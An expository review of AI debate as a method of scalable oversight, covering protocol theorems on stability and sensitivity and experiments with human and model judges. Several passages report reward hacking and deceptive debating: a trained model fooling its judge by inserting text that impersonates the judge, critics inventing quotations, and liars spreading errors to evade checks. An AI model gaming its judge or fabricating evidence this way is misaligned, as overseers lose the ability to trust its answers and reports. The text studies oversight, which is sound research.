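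In the example with x, Bob says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to contain it. Each of Alice's sub-claims then has a 90% chance of being true, although her main claim is certainly false. Alice cannot find the factor either, so if she picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, for an average gain of zero.

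But a dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a true claim. Suppose x is prime, and Bob claims that one of the ten ranges contains a factor. His estimate for each range is off by only 0.1. If he does the same in the next two rounds, the error shrinks to 0.01 and then 0.001, and Alice's reward for exposing him shrinks with it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the true answers to its sub-claims are randomly changed so that each is wrong with probability at most ε, the main conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. A claim that needs all ten of its sub-claims has ρ = 10, because if one sub-claim picked at random is wrong, each is wrong with probability 1/10 but the claim is always wrong. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses when Bob's estimates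 finally have to match the truth.

An honest Alice wins if her argument is stable and she knows the answers to all her sub-claims. A dishonest Alice cannot gain on average, even if her argument is unstable. Without stability, the debate may therefore fail to confirm a true claim, but it still does not reward a false one on average.

The guarantee is weaker than the one in doubly-efficient debate. It holds on average over many questions, not for each question, and Bob has to adapt his strategy to the one Alice has already chosen. The bound on the computing power he needs contains a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of sub-claims per round. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. The first version, from 2025, defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found the error, and the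 July 2026 version corrects it.

### Choosing sub-claims by sensitivity

In October 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Bob again does not need to know which sub-claim is false, only how the sub-claims support the main claim:

1. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Her answers must add up to her claim under a rule that everyone agreed on beforehand.
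2. Bob computes how sensitive the claim is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim.

Suppose the main claim counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice names 66 papers that she says are correct and support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers meet both conditions, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he finds a false one with probability at least 17/66, or a little over 1/4.

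Sensitivity here means fractional block sensitivity. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the main claim has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all sub-claims, and Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. With a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers, the total is 66/17, or just under 4.

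| What Alice says | Errors needed to overturn her claim | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support it | 50 | 1.98 |
| 66 papers support it | 17 | 3.88 |
| 65 papers support it | 16 | 4.06 |
| 50 papers support it | 1 | 50 |
| Every one of 99 steps must hold | 1 | 99 |

If the limit is 4, Alice needs at least 66 papers. With exactly 50, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, so Bob would have to check them all, and Alice loses under the rule even if all 50 are sound. The search for factors of x, divided into ten ranges, also fails because its sensitivity is 10. If x is prime, Alice can use a less sensitive argument based on the Miller–Rabin test, in which a prime passes every trial and a composite number passes at most a quarter of them. She can claim that x passes most of 99 random trials, which has a sensitivity below 2.

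When Alice's main claim is false, Bob moves to a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, where ρ is the limit on sensitivity. After d rounds, he reaches a false statement with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1/64. To catch a liar with probability 99%, the debaters repeat the debate 293 times, so people answer 293 questions. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, the full argument has 970,299 statements at its lowest level.

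The number of debates needed still grows exponentially with depth. With ten rounds, ρ^d is about a million, and reaching the same confidence takes almost five million debates. But an honest Alice wins every debate for which she has an argument below the limit, whatever Bob does, and an honest Bob has the same chance of catching her on every false claim. Neither has to guess the other's strategy, unlike in prover-estimator debate.

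Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, even a checker who sees the whole argument and has Bob's honest help must query the box at least about ρ^d times. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 rounds, the checker needs at least 63 queries to be right 99% of the time.

The majority example shows why. If all of Alice's answers are right and 17 of her 66 supporting papers are then secretly made bad, the majority changes, but a checker who asks about one of the 66 finds a bad one only about a quarter of the time. If each paper's soundness depends on a similar majority one level down, a single question at that level finds a changed answer about one time in 16, and one level further down about one time in 64.

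This lower bound is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where one human answer can be enough, because the bound also counts the times Bob consults human judgement himself, for example by predicting what a person would say. If he can predict the answers to all 970,299 questions at the bottom of the argument, he can point to a false one, and the judge has to check only that. Li and colleagues conclude that going further would require looking inside human judgement instead of treating it as a black box, though they doubt that anyone could read its "code".

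Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. They show that one prover is enough if the argument is stable, meaning that its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human answers change. Against a prover limited to polynomial time, the judge needs a number of answers proportional to 1/ε. In the example with 66 papers, any 16 of the 99 answers can change without affecting the majority, so ε is about 0.16. The whole computation has to be fixed at the start, unlike in the recursive protocols. Earlier work by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan rules out an efficient protocol with one prover for arguments that depend on every answer being right.

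### What short local checks leave out

Optimists about debate think that a person can settle a dispute by checking one small step without understanding the rest. Irving and colleagues imagine an argument over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in a certain lemma, and the debate narrows to four statements: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and therefore the free functor is unique. Alice accepts the first three and rejects the last. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the last statement follows from the others, so Bob wins. Alice cannot then attack a different statement, because she has already committed to where the first mistake is.

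The sceptics reply that somebody must still check that the small steps add up to the conclusion. In the proof, ordinary logic guarantees that they do. In the example with 99 papers, they add up only if a claim is true whenever most published papers support it. If journals rarely publish studies that find no effect, 66 sound papers could support a false claim. Bob would find nothing wrong with any of them, and the judge would answer every small question correctly and still reach the wrong verdict.

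Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify the rule. This assumption is easier to defend where simple rules are enough, because many debates can share a rule that people verify only once, and the rule can reject any division into sub-claims that is not obviously valid. But Irving and colleagues themselves point out that sophisticated arguments may need methods of weighing evidence that the judge does not understand, and that a debater may be unable to convince the judge that those methods are sound.

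Another worry is that a liar could spread errors so thinly that no single check is likely to find one. Optimists answer with the limit on sensitivity, which works against Alice's false statements as long as the judge recognises them. It does not protect against the judge's own errors. In the three-round example, Alice can support a false conclusion with 17 false sub-claims, each of which rests on 17 more, and so on down to 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 false statements at the bottom, about 0.5% of the total. If the judge wrongly accepts exactly those and is right about the other 99.5%, Bob can never catch her, however often they repeat the debate.

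Random errors would almost never line up like this, and asking several people each question makes them even rarer. But Alice chooses how to divide her claim, so she can steer the debate towards questions that people tend to get wrong. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed the case of a judge who errs on some questions as an open problem for doubly-efficient debate, and the 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate still lists systematic human errors as a problem for future protocols.

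## Experiments on people and models judging long debates

Most experiments on debate limit what the judge can see but not what the judge can remember. The debaters have read a long text that the judge has not, and the judge can reread their arguments freely. A log-space referee, by contrast, can always reread the question but can store almost nothing of the debate. The experiments therefore test the effects of missing information more than the effects of forgetting, although some vary the length of the debate or how much the judge can reason.

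### Judges who see only quotations

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, 12 of them from a university debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. Two debaters read a science-fiction story about 27,700 characters long and argued for different answers to a question about it. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge had not read the story and decided when to end the debate.

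In a second set of sessions, the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 sessions with one adviser. The debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for the adviser sessions, and showed the judge only 3.5% of the story. When GPT-4 played the debaters and the adviser, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of adviser sessions, which was not a significant difference.

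Michael and colleagues also penalized judges for each extra round. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 per extra round. A judge who gave the right answer 80% therefore gained from another round only if it raised that probability to about 83% or more. In a third of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the judge had stopped too soon, either after a single round or right after changing sides. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the truthful debater, even though a panel beside the transcript listed the quotations in story order. Sessions were about 1,000 words long, and only 4% of the wrong verdicts involved a debate that was hard to follow.

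*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger model debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. The debates had three rounds and at most 900 words. The 21 human judges had passed a training phase, and each received 47 questions in the final test.

| Judges | Question only | One adviser | Debate |
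|---|---|---|---|
| People, human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| People, model debaters (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models, model debaters (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human judges in the second study spent more than 1,000 hours on 6,476 verdicts, an average of over nine minutes per verdict. When Khan and colleagues excluded debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. Letting judges ask questions between rounds did not make human judges more accurate and made model judges less accurate. The questions that help a log-space verifier are random challenges, and a judge reading a debate about a story has no obvious way to devise them.

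The theorems also assume that both debaters play perfectly. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, so the truthful side gained more from skill than the lying side. They tested only models that existed by early 2024. Michael and colleagues warn that their human debaters may have missed a strong strategy for lying, in which case their 84% accuracy figure is too optimistic.

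Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested how far these results depend on the hidden text. They used four models of different strength as judges on nine tasks with 128 questions each. When only the debaters could see an article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all the judges did even better when they could read the article themselves. On tasks without a hidden text, such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, debate gave the judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Much of the gain in the story experiments therefore came from debaters supplying facts that the experimenters had withheld. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes the same criticism of most positive results since then.

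The story experiments come closest to the theorems about judges who read only a few symbols. A judge who saw 3.5% of a story saw almost 1,000 characters, far more than the roughly 15 bits needed to specify one position in 27,700. This does not contradict the prediction that the amount a judge reads grows only logarithmically, because all the stories were of similar length. Testing the growth rate would take stories 10 and 100 times as long.

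### People who already have an opinion

These experiments could not test belief bias, which Irving and colleagues feared most, because readers rarely have a view on an unfamiliar story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested it with claims about COVID-19. Its human judges, who held either mainstream or sceptical views of the disease, read either a debate between two AI systems or the case made by a single AI adviser. Compared with the adviser, debate improved accuracy by 10% overall, by 15.2% among judges with mainstream views and by 4.7% among sceptics. Debate also made judges less likely to abandon a correct view, whereas the adviser tended to make them more confident whether or not they were right.

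*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports an experiment with 507 people in which each debate judge read only one debate. The ten topics were little-known scientific and technical developments. About half of the judges started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued over a specific claim, each taking three turns of at most 100 words, so a debate was at most 600 words long.

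Judges who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while those who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate was statistically significant. But that group started well below the others, which were close to 50%, so part of its 16-point gain may be a return to chance. Carro and colleagues also asked a separate group about a related claim that the debate had not covered. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

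The 57.6% accuracy is an average over many questions. On a question that most people get wrong after the debate, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict by majority vote. If every judge instead had an independent 57.6% chance of being right on every question, a majority vote of about 230 judges would be right 99% of the time.

Small panels of people did help. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by each judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. People who discussed the debate in groups of two to four were no more accurate after the discussion (62.2%) than before it (63.0%).

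### Model judges that see everything

Model judges in the same study had probably seen the facts in training, and debate sometimes made them worse. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven models did no better than panels of three. In three-judge panels of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it during discussion 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a lone judge with the wrong answer. Copies of one model benefit less from repetition because they share errors, and the benefit depends on errors being independent.

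Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, hid nothing from the judge. A strong model wrote a computer program or solved a visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. They scored the judge by averaging its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. Compared with a format in which the first model defended its answer alone, the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two.

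The critic helped only in pairs where it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. As a judge, gpt-oss-20B often failed to check the criticism. Without a critic, it had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of the cases where its verdict was correct. With a critic in the transcript, that share fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge summarised the criticism instead of checking it.

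A formal verifier always carries out its check, because the check is its program. A theorem can therefore establish what a judge could decide by checking every disputed step, but not whether a given judge will check them. The drop in checking also means that a second debater can reduce a judge's work, which the formal models do not allow for.

### More rounds and longer arguments

The best debates in the experiments were usually short, although in theory hard questions need many rounds and extra rounds never hurt a judge, who can ignore them.

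Khan and colleagues ran debates about stories for up to six rounds on 400 questions. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one and found no significant change. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and kept only the opening statements, the judge gave the same verdict as before on 94% to 99% of questions in the three pairs where debate had helped.

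Some judges got much worse. In *When to Trust Context* (2025), models debated whether to trust a passage containing an error that the researchers had inserted. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy as the judge.

| Rounds of debate | Average over all errors | Subtlest errors | Most blatant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.3% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 45.7% | 35.0% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 45.3% | 33.3% | 55.0% |

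Small errors were easier to overlook in longer debates, but large ones remained visible. *MADRAG* (2026) describes a system in which one model praises a student's essay, another criticises it, and a judge marks it. A second exchange sharply reduced the judge's agreement with the reference marks. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) varied the length from one to six rounds, and more debate helped up to a point. The judge was best at recognising fake news after four rounds for items of up to 100 words, and after five for items of 100 to 300 words.

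These results do not contradict the theorems, because one good quotation can settle most reading questions, and further rounds then add nothing. But they weaken the assumption that the truthful debater can always use another turn at least as well as the liar. Khan and colleagues suggest that the liar becomes more persuasive to model judges as the rounds go on.

Longer arguments have a similar effect. Khan and colleagues told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words per turn, and the GPT-4-Turbo judge preferred the longer arguments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model from Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash family learned to solve competition mathematics problems and criticise its own solutions, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without a word limit, training rewarded the critic for writing longer and longer replies, and it soon won on almost every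 problem. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake.

With the limits in place, debate training reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% on new problems, compared with 72.6% for training without a critic and 77.3% for training on the true answers. Accuracy stayed near its peak under debate training, but without a critic it declined as the model learned to fool the judge, most often by inserting text that impersonated the judge.

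People have judged only short debates in these experiments, from 600 words in the study of scientific topics that excluded COVID to about 1,000 in the story debates. Debates of that length take three to five minutes to read. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* warns that a debate between stronger systems could grow too long for a person to follow. It proposes that the two systems first work out what they agree on, so that the judge sees only what they still dispute.

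### Judges with little room to think

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, its context window, is usually measured in tokens, or pieces of words. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) varied the window for models that debate among themselves and answer without a separate judge. Five models ran with windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. As the transcript grew, they had no room left to write an answer, and the scoring program counted the empty answers as mistakes. On one set of science questions, a model scored 24% with a window of 16,000 tokens and 82% with 131,000. Over 276 comparisons, debate seemed to lower accuracy by 1.84 points compared with sampling several answers, but the gap shrank to 0.06 points once every affected model had the larger window.

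This limit on memory differs from the one in the theorems. A log-space referee overwrites its notes as it goes and never runs out of space, whereas these models kept everything until they could not continue. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), in which the judge could not see the image under discussion, mentions summarising the transcript as a remedy but warns that a summary may lose something important.

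The experiment nearest to a judge with little working memory is part of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The researchers turned off the judge's written reasoning, which serves a model as scratch paper, and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge could still read the whole exchange, like a log-space referee that can reread. They compared three formats:

1. The judge sees only the solution.
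2. The judge also sees a critique.
3. The judge also sees the solver's reply to the critique.

The weakened judge performed best in the third format and worst in the first, and the trained models ranked in the same order by accuracy. When the reply was included, training with the weakened judge produced a model almost as accurate as training with a normal judge on the critique alone. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the reply made no difference.

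This result fits the theory best, since weak verifiers should gain most from longer exchanges. But under the second format, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the weakened judge tended to believe it. Removing the scratch paper also makes a model worse at mathematics, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of less memory from those of less ability. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, letting judges reason in writing before their verdict either made no difference or lowered their accuracy.

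### Human memory

None of these studies varied how much a human judge could remember while keeping the debate the same. The closest is an older experiment, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges had 90 seconds to look at a story, in some cases with quotations and an argument for each answer. Then everything disappeared, and they had 30 seconds to choose an answer. The researchers selected the wrong answers in two different ways.

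| What the judge saw | Accuracy, first kind | Accuracy, second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Story and quotations | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% |

The quotations helped, but the arguments reduced the gain. Reading the arguments used up some of the 90 seconds, so the time limit, the judges' memory or the arguments themselves may explain the result. The debaters also spoke only once and could not answer each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments and kept only the 16 best of 32 judges, but the debates still did not help. Before they saw the story, the judges were more confident than the researchers had expected.

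In 2001 Nelson Cowan estimated that young adults can hold about four separate items in mind when they cannot rehearse or group them. Most adults can repeat a list of about seven digits. A log-space referee with 40 bits of memory can store 12 decimal digits, more than most adults can repeat unless the digits form familiar groups, and it changes them at every step without error. These memory tests use meaningless lists, though, and a person who follows an argument can remember far more of it because the parts make sense together.

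Jurors resemble a judge who hears a debate once, because they listen to hours of conflicting testimony and often cannot reread it. In an experiment that David Rosenhan and colleagues published in 1994, mock jurors who took notes on a videotaped trial recalled more of it than those who did not. Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod studied real American trials in which only some juries could take notes, and found little sign that notes improved jurors' memory of the evidence. Real jurors also hear the lawyers' closing speeches and can remind one another of what witnesses said, which may make up for missing notes.

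A full transcript lets a log-space referee decide every problem in PSPACE rather than only those in P. Notes are a weaker aid, because a juror must choose what to write down before knowing which detail the verdict will depend on. The juror studies measure recall and verdicts at one length of trial, so they cannot show how much more a person could judge with a transcript as the dispute grows. They also do not test jurors against an optimal liar, who would know what the jurors had left out of their notes.
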